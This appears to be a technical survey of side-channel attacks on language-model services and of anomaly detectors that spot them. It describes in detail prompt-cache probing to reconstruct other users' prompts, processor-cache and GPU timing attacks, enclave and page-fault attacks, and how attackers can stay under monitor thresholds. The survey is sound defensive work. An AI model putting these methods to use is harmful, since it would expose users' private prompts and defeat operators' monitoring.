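# Detecting side-channel attacks on AI systems from unusual timing and memory activity

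## Side channels in AI systems and the basics of anomaly detection

A side channel is information that leaks from a computer through timing, memory use, power consumption or network traffic rather than through a program's intended output. A side-channel attack collects this information and infers a secret from it, such as an encryption key, a model's design, or what another user typed into a chatbot. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts side channels among the main privacy risks of applications built on large language models, along with the better-known problem of models memorizing their training data.

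Most of the leaks come from sharing hardware or services. A provider saves money by running many customers' requests on the same processors, memory and GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most large models). A customer or user who shares hardware or a service is called a tenant. When two tenants use the same resource, one tenant's activity can change how quickly the resource responds to the other, who can measure the response time. Preventing tenants from sharing the resource, called isolation, closes the leak but gives up some or all of the savings. Anomaly detection allows sharing and looks for unusual activity.

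### How a prompt cache leaks

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant that runs on a language model. User A asks it for a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August. User B cannot see A's messages, but sends requests with the same wording and other cities and months, and times the answers. Atlanta in June takes the usual time. Orlando in June is faster, because the server has already done the work for the words up to "Orlando". B keeps the city, tries each month, and gets the fastest answer at August. Each timed request is a probe, meaning one measurement by an attacker. With a hundred plausible cities, B needs at most 112 probes to find the city and then the month, compared with 1,200 to try every pair. If the application adds the day's date after the request, B may also learn when A asked by typing candidate dates in the same place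 and timing the answers.

The speed difference comes from how a language model processes a prompt and generates an answer. The model takes in the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, prefill, it processes the whole prompt together and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer of the network. The model uses these to determine which parts of the earlier text matter for the next token. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. In the second stage, decoding, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The server keeps the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

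A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same tokens (a shared prefix), their keys and values for that prefix are also the same. A server can therefore save these results in a prompt cache and reuse them for later requests. The prompts must match exactly from the first token. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that has processed "The quick brown fox jumps". It can reuse most of that work for "The quick brown fox runs" but none of it for "A quick brown fox jumps".

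A cache hit occurs when the requested data is already in the cache, and a cache miss when it is not. A hit on a long prefix lets the server skip most of the prefill, which shortens the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. The test used a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens and ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. An ordinary customer can also measure TTFT. Gu and colleagues note that limiting the answer to a single token is enough, because the total response time is then the TTFT.

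Real caches are coarser than the travel example suggests. vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores prefixes in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and an attacker must guess a whole block correctly to see a cache hit. SGLang, another serving program, stores prefixes in a tree and matches them more finely. Commercial services set a minimum length for caching. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching gives 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives 512 for its newest models. On these services, a ten-word itinerary request could leak, if at all, only when it follows a long run of shared instructions.

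The gap between hits and misses is also far from constant. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that it grows with the length of the prefix and the size of the model, and that it shrinks on faster GPUs. Under heavy load it nearly disappears, because time spent waiting in the queue swamps the time saved on prefill. What counts for the attacker is the size of the gap relative to the ordinary scatter of response times. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) expresses this as

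d = (average miss time − average hit time) / s

where s is the pooled variability of the two sets of times. When d is near zero, hits and misses overlap and a single probe says little.

An attacker can respond by measuring again, but the first probe puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, so a second copy will hit whether or not anyone else sent those words. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, cleared the old entries by sending batches of irrelevant requests, which adds to the traffic that a monitor can see.

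The attack works only if A and B share a cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish caches that serve one user, caches that serve one organization, and global caches that serve everybody. Their audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024 found global sharing at seven, and at least five providers made changes after learning the results. OpenAI and Anthropic now state that different organizations do not share caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) confirmed in late 2025 that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks did not share caches between accounts when customers connected directly. Sharing returned when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under its own credentials, although at OpenAI only 4.8% of the cross-account probes hit the cache. At Groq the timing test was inconclusive, but the service's responses reported how many tokens had come from the cache, so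 an attacker there would not have needed to measure timing.

The two-user problem is therefore probably most likely to arise today where one account serves many people: an application with its own customers, a gateway, or a company that runs its own model server. OpenAI's guide calls what user B does "cache-hit probing" and recommends separate cache keys for separate customers to help prevent it.

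### Processor caches

The same kind of leak has existed in hardware for much longer. A processor cache is a small, fast memory on a chip that holds copies of recently used data from the slower main memory. Hit and miss mean the same as before. Because the cache is small, new data pushes old data out, and because several programs share it, its contents reflect what all of them have been doing. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023), a survey of attempts to detect cache attacks, describes two main ways to exploit this.

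Reload-based measurement needs memory shared by the attacker and the victim, such as a common software library. The attacker removes some of the shared data from the cache, waits, and then times its own access to it. A fast access means that the victim used the data in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. Flush+Reload is the best-known version. Probing a prompt cache works on nearly the same principle, with a shared prefix in place of the shared library.

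Contention-based measurement requires the attacker and victim to share a cache, but not data. The cache consists of many small sets, each with room for a few entries. In Prime+Probe, the usual technique, the attacker fills one or more sets with its own data, waits, and then times its access to that data. A slow access suggests that the victim's data has pushed the attacker's out.

In a cache attack, the attacker resets the cache, waits and measures, usually many times. This causes cache misses, which modern chips can count in hardware performance counters, registers that record such events for debugging and tuning. Detectors on processors mostly read these counters. Research on these detectors developed around encryption software, where early attacks recovered secret keys. A detector's success against attacks on encryption programs is weak evidence that it will catch attacks on a language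 model, whose normal memory traffic looks quite different.

### From measurement to alarm

Anomaly detection begins with a measurement, such as the number of cache misses per millisecond, the number of similar requests from one account, or the running time of a program inside an enclave (a hardware-protected area that shields programs from the operating system). A monitor compares the measurement with a baseline, the record of normal activity, and turns the difference into a score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

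Suppose the operator of the travel assistant counts how many different endings each account tries after the same opening words in an hour, and that this count normally averages 3, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 2. A simple score is the count minus 3, divided by 2. Someone who compares five destinations scores 1, while User B, after 40 guesses, scores 18.5. If the threshold is 6, an account raises an alarm once it has tried more than 15 endings in an hour. A lower threshold would catch an attacker who guesses more slowly, but it would also flag more legitimate users who are comparing many destinations.

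Three rates describe how well such a monitor works. The counts below are again invented, for 10,000 account-hours of which 100 contain an attack.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. It drops as attacks become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Many publications instead report accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99%, slightly more than this detector's 98.9%.

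Detectors also differ in what they compare activity with. A signature-based detector compares it with known attacks. Kosasih describes this approach as more accurate for attacks already on file but more likely to miss new ones. An anomaly-based detector compares activity with normal behavior, so it can catch new attacks, but it may also raise an alarm when a harmless program changes what it does, for instance after a software update or during a sudden rush of customers. A common form is the one-class detector, which is fitted only to normal activity and flags whatever differs from it. It misses attacks that stay within the normal range, for instance because the attacker works slowly or mixes the probes with ordinary work. Signature-based and anomaly-based detectors can both use anything from a fixed limit on one number to a machine-learning classifier.

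### The bet on repeated measurement

Monitoring for side-channel attacks assumes that an attacker must measure repeatedly and that honest users do not. Yan and Zhang (2026) explain the reasoning for prompt caches in *Mirage*. Each probe yields a few bits of information at most, little more than hit or miss, while a secret worth stealing contains many more. The attacker must therefore try many different continuations of the same prefix. In experiments by Song and colleagues, an attack to recover a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives its model) needed an average of 111.46 queries for each recovered token.

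The second half of the bet, about honest users, depends on what the monitor counts. Cache hits alone don't indicate an attack. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that Claude and Codex drew about 96% of their prompt tokens from the prefix cache. Hits across users are common too, and Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to 30% reuse between different users in real prompt datasets. Even a long series of requests with the same opening can come from an honest user, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation at each step with a little more added at the end. User B's requests instead fork repeatedly at the same point, so counting forks is more promising than counting hits or requests.

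The first half fails when the attacker has only one question. Addagada points out that if a bank's application uses a fixed template, an outsider who knows the template can send a single request with an account number filled in and learn from the response time whether someone has recently asked about that account. If the timing is clear enough, the attacker doesn't need to repeat the request, so a monitor has no repetition to detect. A pattern appears only if the attacker goes on to try a list of account numbers.

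## Deciding which attacks a monitor can see

An attacker can use the same leak to test one bank account number, which takes a single request, or to reconstruct a whole prompt, which takes thousands. Because a monitor records activity, detection depends more on what the attacker has to do than on which secret the attacker wants.

*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on language-model services into active and passive ones. An active attacker interacts with the model, or with the system it runs on, while other people are using it, for instance by sending requests or disturbing a shared cache. A passive attacker only observes signals, such as encrypted network traffic. Some researchers also use "passive" for an attacker who sends no requests but keeps refilling a processor cache to learn what the victim does there. For detection, that attacker is active, because refilling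 the cache changes the machine's state.

An attack's activity helps a defender only if someone other than the attacker can record it. A cloud host can read its hardware's counters and scheduling records, and a service operator can log requests to its model. The victim program can measure little beyond its own running time, but when the host is the attacker, that may be the only record the defender can trust.

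### Guessing prompts through a shared prompt cache

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed other users' prompts on a server that ran SGLang and the model Llama2-13B on one A100 GPU. Their attack, PromptPeek, recovered a prompt one token at a time. The attacker used a second language model to propose likely next tokens, sent these guesses to the server, and observed the order in which the answers came back. By default, SGLang moved the waiting request with the longest cached prefix to the front of the queue, so the answer to a correct guess came back before the answers to wrong ones.

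With no prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the prompt in 95% of cases. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from a commercial marketplace, it recovered 56 completely and 102 partially. The attack averaged 212 guesses per token and 4,843 per prompt, and a few hard tokens accounted for most of those guesses. When the attacker already knew either the template or the user's entries, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, though some took over a thousand. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

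A damaging attack can take far fewer requests than these averages. In one case, the attacker knew the template of a fitness application and needed only 60 requests to learn a user's sex, age, weight and height. A monitor that raises an alert only after hundreds of guesses would miss this attack.

But the published counts leave out some of the traffic. PromptPeek sends identical filler requests before and after each batch of guesses so that it can tell what order the answers came in. Each set of fillers must be larger than the number of requests the server can run at once. The test server could run 16, so every batch came with more than 32 fillers, each asking for a single token of output. These bursts are conspicuous in a request log and would stand out most on a quiet server. PromptPeek also works best on a quiet server, because above about 200 simulated users, other people's requests began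 to push the target prompt out of memory before the attack could finish.

An attacker who measures TTFT directly doesn't need the fillers but has to repeat measurements. Song and colleagues reported 111 requests per recovered token, which is fewer than six guesses. They timed each guess ten times, each time alongside a control prompt that was almost certain to miss, so one guess took 20 requests. Timing each guess once would have been harder to notice but less reliable. With one timing, an attacker could recognize 88% of hits but would mistake 10% of misses for hits, while with ten the figures were 99% and 0.3%. Their longest recovery, 81 tokens of a hidden system prompt, took 513 guesses and 10,260 requests. An operator who counts requests would therefore get a figure 20 times higher than one who counts distinct guesses.

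Better guessing reduces both figures. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker's model on text from the victim's field and gave it extra training on the specialist words that are hardest to predict. They then attacked financial and medical questions on an SGLang server. The results below are for a small attacker's model with 3 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Requests per token, untrained | Requests per token, trained | Success within 500 requests, untrained | Success within 500 requests, trained |
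|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.81 | 19.29 | 2% | 88% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 41.99 | 21.60 | 18% | 29.3% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.50 | 208.72 | 0% | 11% |

The gain depends on knowing the field. A model trained on finance needed 966.59 requests per token on the medical research questions, about 50% more than the untrained model. But a dishonest employee who shares a hospital's or a bank's private model server knows the field well enough. The financial result is the most worrying for someone building a monitor, because a limit chosen to catch an attacker who needs 240 requests per token may miss one who needs 19, and nothing suggests that 19 is the minimum.

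These attacks all reconstruct text that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker who already has a text and only checks whether someone else has used it is much harder to spot. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's commercial service, where all users shared one developer account. The attacker had 200 documents and tried to find out which ones another user had uploaded. One probe per document gave the right answer 89% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. A single probe was enough because the documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long. Each probe appears in the log as an ordinary upload, so, as with the bank account numbers, only a long series of them might attract attention.

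An attack that needs few probes may still need many other requests to clear the cache. Some applications use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new request has a similar meaning, even if it is worded differently. Song and colleagues used one such cache to test whether a user had asked about a particular person and a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of the matching requests, and five detected 95.4%. Between rounds, however, the attacker had to clear their own requests from the cache, which took 1,000 unrelated requests. Clearing the KV cache took about 15 unrelated requests in five seconds. A monitor that looks only for similar requests would miss these deliberately dissimilar ones.

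### Watching the processor cache beside a local model

A model running on one's own computer has no shared prompt cache, but it still shares the processor with other programs. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reconstructed the text that local models wrote. A model produces each token as a number, and the processor looks up the corresponding piece of text in a table. Different tokens sit at different places in the table, so looking them up touches different parts of the processor cache. The processor does this lookup even when the model runs entirely on a GPU.

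The attacking program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same physical core as the lookup, which many processors allow because each core can run two programs at once. The attack combines the two techniques from the previous section. Flush+Reload on the shared library code reveals that a lookup is about to happen, and Prime+Probe then measures all 64 sets of the core's smallest data cache. The first step caught 97.66% of 1.2 million test lookups without a false alarm. The second step was much less precise because thousands of tokens share the 64 sets, and a classifier identified the token from one measurement less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into plausible text.

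On general conversations, another language model judged between 57% and 87% of the full reconstructions to be equivalent in meaning to the original, depending on the computer, the software and the model attacked. The judge could be lenient. For example, it accepted an opening about cyanobacteria and fungi where the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. These tests also matched cache measurements to existing texts. The researchers' attack on a live agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, is the better guide to the real threat. Its success rate for the opening of each answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test.

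The attack leaves traces at two stages. In the first, the attacker learns how tokens map to cache activity on that server by sending it prompts and measuring the cache while it answers. This took 250 requests asking the model to repeat chosen words. About 7,650 ordinary-looking requests over roughly three hours gave a similar result. A local server that logs requests would record either set. The mapping changes when the server restarts, so the attacker must then learn it again.

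After that, the attacker sends nothing, so a request log can't reveal the attack at this stage. The attacker must measure the cache once for each output token and cannot repeat the measurement, because the model has already moved on to the next token. But the attacking program is still flushing and reloading one piece of code in a tight loop, and refilling the cache at every token. Processor counters can register that activity. The cloud host could read them on a rented server, while the owner's operating system or security software would have to do so on a laptop.

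### Timing one's own work on a shared GPU

GPU attacks have mostly relied on two programs competing for the same cache or memory. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, showed that an attack can work without this competition. By default, programs sharing an NVIDIA GPU take turns, each running for a short time slice. The attacker runs a tiny program that only counts through an empty loop, and times it with standard functions that any user may call. If the loop is still running when its slice ends, the measured time includes the next program's turn. By repeating the measurement, the attacker can see how the victim's use of the GPU rises and falls.

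Kim and colleagues used this to tell which of 20 known image-recognition models a victim was training. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 94.40% across three generations of GPUs. Other programs running on the same GPU weakened the attack. The score was 85.87% when the number of these programs was constant and fell as low as 50.16% when it varied a lot. The attack also reveals less than a stolen prompt would, because the attacker learns only which design from a known list is in training and nothing about the data or the trained weights.

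The attack is hard for a monitor to detect because its loop runs in a single thread and performs no memory operations. A detector that looks for unusual cache or memory traffic therefore has almost nothing to measure. However, the attacker must launch the loop repeatedly, and the GPU's driver has to schedule every launch. A host with access to the scheduling records could look for a program that repeatedly requests GPU time but does no useful work with it. The victim might notice that its training has slowed down, but a legitimate program sharing the GPU would have the same effect.

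### When the host is the attacker

Some customers don't trust the company that runs the hardware. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, distinguish enclaves such as Intel SGX, which protect selected parts of an application, from confidential virtual machines such as Intel TDX, which protect an entire virtual machine. In both cases the host cannot read the protected memory directly, but it still controls when the protected program runs and which physical memory it gets. Both kinds of control create side channels.

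In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues used the first power to copy the design of neural networks inside SGX enclaves. The host sets a timer that interrupts the enclave after roughly every instruction, and records how long each step took. A single step reveals almost nothing because most instructions take similar amounts of time, but a long series has recognizable patterns. The researchers matched these patterns first to functions in the software and then to smaller blocks of code, from which they worked out the number, type and settings of the network's layers. Accuracy was 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% for models built with three common software libraries. The attacker needed to know which library the victim used, but not the kind of model.

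The attack interrupts the victim at almost every instruction, and even a small network executes an enormous number of them. It also averages several runs to reduce noise. Few attacks disturb the victim so heavily. The host's logs would show the disturbance clearly, but the host is the attacker and can alter or withhold them. That leaves the enclave to detect the attack, which it can try to do by comparing its running time with what is normal for the same task.

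In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used the second power much more gently. They attacked a language model inside an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine, served by PowerInfer, a program that saves work by skipping the inactive parts of the network. Which parts are active depends on the text, so the pattern of memory reads does too. The host temporarily blocks selected pages of memory. When the model tries to read one, it causes a page fault, an interruption that passes control to the host and reveals which page the model tried to read. The host then uses its own copy of the model to search for the text that would produce the observed pattern.

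The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original (1 is a perfect match). The attacker sent no requests and needed to observe each text only once. The attack depends on the skipping technique and requires the weights of the underlying model. It took more effort, but still worked, when that model had a private adaptation unknown to the attacker.

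Jo and colleagues designed their attack to be hard to detect. They monitored only 100 of the network's artificial neurons, under 0.03% of the relevant total, and removed unnecessary interruptions. The attack slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. A program inside the virtual machine could measure that slowdown, but other work on the same machine or a slightly longer prompt could easily cause the same one. Single-stepping and page blocking both leave evidence in the victim's running time, but they slow the victim by very different amounts.

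### Listening without touching

The remaining attackers only observe, without doing anything to the system. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, Whisper Leak, in which McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of prompts from encrypted traffic between users and language-model services. Encryption hides the words, but someone on the network path can still measure the size and timing of the packets as the answer streams back.

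Alhalawani and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions by placing a small magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. The current in a processor varies with the numbers it is processing, and so does the magnetic field around it. The researchers used these variations to identify, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", the model had just produced. For words absent from the training data, the right token was among the top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67% of cases.

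The researchers made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed, making the model answer with exactly two tokens, and using a signal from the device to mark where each measurement should begin. They don't assume that a real attacker would have that signal, and an attack on ordinary conversation would probably do worse. The main dataset contained 120,750 recordings, far more than the number of requests in most of the prompt-guessing attacks. But in the attack the researchers envisage, the attacker makes the training recordings on another device of the same kind and measures the victim's device only at the end, while it runs exactly as it otherwise would.

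This is why no threshold can help. Let R be everything that the defender records about timing and memory, and let s(R) be the score that a monitor computes from it. An attacker who only picks up signals that the victim emits anyway doesn't change R. The record is then just as likely to take any given value with the attacker present as without, and for every threshold t

P(s(R) > t, given an attack) = P(s(R) > t, given no attack)

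The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-positive rate. A monitor set to raise false alarms in 1% of harmless cases will catch 1% of these attacks, by chance. To catch half of them, it would have to raise an alarm in half of all harmless cases. Precision equals the share of cases that contain an attack, so in the earlier example with 100 attacks in 10,000 account-hours it would be 1% at any threshold. More data or a better classifier would not help, because the equation holds for every way of computing s.

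The argument applies only if the attacker does nothing but listen. Someone on the network path who delays packets to get a clearer signal alters the timing, and a monitor might notice. An external power probe leaves R unchanged, but Park and colleagues describe earlier attacks that read power consumption through a software interface built into Intel processors. A program that keeps polling this interface runs on the victim's machine, where the host could record it. A guard or a camera may spot a probe taped under a circuit board, but that evidence is outside the timing and memory records.

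### Where each attack leaves a trace

In the table, "possible in principle" means that the attack changes a record that someone other than the attacker can keep. The change may still be too small, or too similar to normal activity, to be useful in practice.

| Attack | Activity it requires | Where a trace appears | Who is placed to record it | Detection possible in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
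| Reconstructing a prompt through a shared prompt cache (PromptPeek, OptiLeak, Song and colleagues' token-by-token attack) | Dozens to thousands of requests with a common prefix and different continuations, often with filler or cache-clearing requests | Request log and prompt-cache records | Service operator | Yes, if the operator can link the requests to each other |
| Checking whether someone used a known document | One request per document | One ordinary-looking entry in the request log | Service operator | Only if the attacker tries many documents |
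| Reading a local model's output from the processor cache (Detokenization Leaks) | Hundreds or thousands of learning requests, then constant flushing and refilling of the cache on the same core | Local request log at first, then processor counters | Cloud host, or the owner's operating system on a personal computer | Yes |
| Identifying a model in training on a shared GPU (Timeslice-Sandwich) | Repeated launches of an empty loop | GPU scheduling records, with almost nothing in memory counters | Cloud host | Yes, from scheduling records |
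| Copying a model's design by single-stepping an enclave (DNN Latency Sequencing) | An interrupt after nearly every instruction, over several runs | Running time of the enclave | Victim program, because the host is the attacker | Yes |
| Reading prompts and answers through page faults (SparSEEty) | Blocking selected memory pages while the model runs | A slowdown of 3.7% to 7.2% | Victim program, because the host is the attacker | Yes, but ordinary variation can hide it |
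| Inferring topics from encrypted traffic (Whisper Leak) | Observing packets on the network path | Nowhere in timing or memory records | Nobody | No |
| Reading output from electromagnetic emissions | Holding a probe close to the device | Nowhere in timing or memory records | Nobody | No |

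## Detecting cache attacks with processor counters

An attacker who reads a local model's answers through the processor cache has to keep flushing and refilling that cache, and hardware performance counters record many of the effects. Anyone building a detector on these counters must first decide which events to count, for which programs, and how often.

### What to count, for whom and how often

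Each processor core has a small, very fast first-level cache (L1) and usually a larger second-level one (L2). All cores share the last-level cache, often called L3, and a request that misses at every level goes to main memory. Counters can record how many requests reach a level (cache references) and how many miss. They can also record branch events, such as how often the processor wrongly guessed which way a program would continue.

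A processor can run only a few counters at once. Modern Intel processors have three fixed and four programmable counters per core, according to Das, Werner and colleagues in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*. The fixed counters track instructions and clock cycles, which leaves only the four programmable ones for cache and branch events.

Last-level cache misses are the best single counter for detecting attacks on encryption. *CacheShield* (Briongos and Malagón, 2017) compared 30 counters over a million encryptions or decryptions, with and without a Flush+Reload attack. Decrypting with RSA, a common encryption method, caused about one last-level miss normally and 2,601 under attack. On a measure of how informative each counter was about whether an attack was under way, with a maximum of 1, last-level misses scored 0.885 and the next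 best counter, clock cycles, scored 0.714. Two standard methods for sorting readings into groups put 84% and 91% of the attack readings together when they used last-level misses alone, but only 50% to 60% when they used other counters as well.

A detector meant for a wider range of attacks needs more than one counter. *FortuneTeller* (Gulmezoglu, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) tested 36 events and kept three: hits in the L1 instruction cache (which holds program code), misses in that cache, and misses in the last-level cache. Branch events responded strongly to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that make a processor work ahead on data the attacker isn't allowed to read. But ordinary programs branch so much that a detector based on branch events reached an F-score of only about 0.3.

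Which program to monitor depends on who runs the detector. A host can count events for each suspect program and stop any that looks like an attacker, but the attacker controls that program and can change its behavior. A cloud customer cannot read other tenants' counters, but may be able to read those of the victim program. The attacker has less control over the victim's counters, because the attack works by disturbing the victim's cache. However, an alarm from these counters doesn't identify the attacker, and according to Briongos and Malagón, most cloud providers in 2017 exposed the counters only to customers who rented a whole machine. Counting events for the whole machine avoids tracking hundreds of programs separately, but mixes everyone's activity together.

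Detectors read the counters at intervals ranging from 100 microseconds to one second. The interval has to be shorter than the operation under attack, because the most effective attacks can extract most of a key during a single run. An RSA decryption took around 18 milliseconds on one of Briongos and Malagón's machines, so a detector that took one reading a second would raise its alarm too late.

Shorter intervals can also make a detector worse. Kosasih built a detector that classified each program from its counters. With readings every 100 milliseconds, it made no errors on 2,000 test runs. At 10 milliseconds it missed 43% of attacks, and at 1 millisecond it missed 42.3% and flagged 2.8% of harmless runs. Harmless and malicious programs both have short stretches with very many or very few cache misses, so a brief reading may not be typical of the program. Detectors with short intervals therefore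 need to combine many readings before they raise an alarm.

### Why counts vary

Running the same program twice with the same input can produce different counts. Das and colleagues trace this partly to the operating system, which may schedule the program differently, place its data elsewhere in memory or interrupt it at other moments. Some processors also count certain events more than once. The Pentium D, for instance, overcounted instructions in several situations.

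Measurement tools can also introduce differences in the counts. A tool can read the counters at chosen moments, or have the processor interrupt the program after a set number of events and read them then. Two tools may also start counting at different points. The counters record events from every program that runs on a core, so to get figures for one program, the operating system must save the counts every time it switches to another. A tool that skips this step mixes several programs' events.

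Changing the chip can cause even larger differences. Instruction and branch counts mean much the same on every processor, but cache event counts depend on the chip's internal design, which manufacturers change between generations, so a threshold tuned on one server model may be wrong for its replacement.

Das and colleagues found that only four of 41 security papers that relied on counters acknowledged that counts vary between identical runs. They warn that a variation of 1% to 5% can spoil a detector that depends on small differences. This variation would be harmless for the RSA attack above, where misses rose from one to 2,601, but it becomes serious when the attacker causes few extra misses or the victim has many of its own. A builder should at least record the baseline with the same tool and chip model that the detector will use.

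### Fixed thresholds

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a count passes a fixed limit. Payer, in *HexPADS*, describes a program that reads the counters of every running process once a second and applies this rule:

alarm if M / A > 0.70, and M > 500,000, and F(now) / F(previous) < 0.01

M is the number of last-level cache misses per second and A the number of last-level cache accesses, both averaged over the last 60 readings. F is the number of page faults, which occur when a program tries to use memory that the operating system has not yet made available. The last condition is included because an attack loop reuses the same memory and so causes few page faults.

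HexPADS needs no training. Payer chose its limits by hand after looking at real programs. The harmless program with the most cache misses caused 101,000 a second, while two programs that leaked data through the cache caused about 1.5 million (using Flush+Reload) and 2.3 million (using Prime+Probe). Payer ran the detector on desktops and servers for several days without a false alarm, but did not measure a detection rate. In a retest by Kosasih, it caught 861 of 1,000 attack runs and flagged none of 1,000 harmless ones.

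The averaging delays detection of some attacks and misses others. HexPADS fills all 60 places with a new program's first reading, so it can almost immediately catch a program that attacks from the start. But if a quiet program begins to cause 1.5 million misses a second, the average takes 20 seconds to reach 500,000. An attacker who worked at that rate for 15 seconds of every minute, or continuously at a quarter of it, would stay below the limit. Payer acknowledges that attackers can slow down, but argues that a slower attack also collects more noise and eventually stops working.

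Dividing the misses by another count can make the limit fairer to busy programs. Gruss, Maurice and colleagues (2015), in *Flush+Flush*, used

alarm if (cache misses) / (instruction-address lookups) ≥ 2.35

with a similar limit for cache references. The processor looks up addresses in a small table to find a program's code in memory. An attack is usually a tiny loop, which needs few lookups, so its ratio is high. Flush+Reload scored 694, compared with 0.15 for scrolling through Twitter in a browser and 2.35 for a video game. But a harmless test program that did nothing except read and write large arrays scored 58.53, so this limit would flag it as well.

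### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum detector adds up small excesses over time. This lets it catch an attack in which no single reading looks unusual. In its common form, the score after reading t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − b − k)

where x(t) is the new miss count, b is the normal average and k is the allowance, an amount by which a reading may exceed the average without raising the score. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. The score can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that an attacker could use later.

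The series below is invented. The normal average is 2 misses per reading and the limit is 10. Reading 4 is a harmless burst, and an attack begins at reading 7.

| Reading | Misses | Score, allowance 1 | Score, allowance 2 | Score, allowance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
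| 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 12 (alarm) | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 20 | 11 (alarm) | 0 |

Every reading during the attack is lower than the harmless burst, so a fixed threshold on single readings could not catch the attack without also flagging the burst. With an allowance of 2, the cumulative sum raises no alarm during the burst and raises one at reading 12, the sixth of the attack. Lowering the allowance to 1 moves the alarm up to reading 9 but makes false alarms more likely. If the burst had lasted for two readings of 9 misses, the score would have reached 12 and triggered an alarm, while an allowance of 2 would have kept it at 10, just below the alarm level.

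With an allowance k of 4, the detector never raises an alarm, because it subtracts 4 misses from each reading and the attack adds only about 3.8 on average. If an attack adds e misses per reading, the delay before an alarm is roughly h / (e − k) readings, which grows without limit as e approaches k. An attacker who knows the allowance can avoid detection by slowing the attack until e is just below k.

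CacheShield applies this idea to the victim's last-level misses, with a reading every 100 microseconds. Briongos and Malagón noticed that encryption programs cause a burst of misses as they start and then almost none, because their data fits in the cache. They therefore took zero as the normal count. They could not know in advance how many misses an attack would cause, so CacheShield estimates this as it runs:

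g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + log[(x + 1) / (|x − a| + 1)])

Here x is the new miss count and a is the estimated count under attack. The estimate starts at 12.5 and moves 5% of the way toward each reading that contains a miss. The logarithm is positive, and the score rises, only when x exceeds half of a, so half of a serves as the allowance. At the start, a reading needs at least seven misses in 100 microseconds to raise the score.

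The alarm limit is 10 × log(a + 1). One reading can add at most log(a + 1), so an alarm needs at least ten readings, or 1 millisecond. Actual delays averaged 3 to 13 milliseconds, depending on the attack, the machine and the encryption program.

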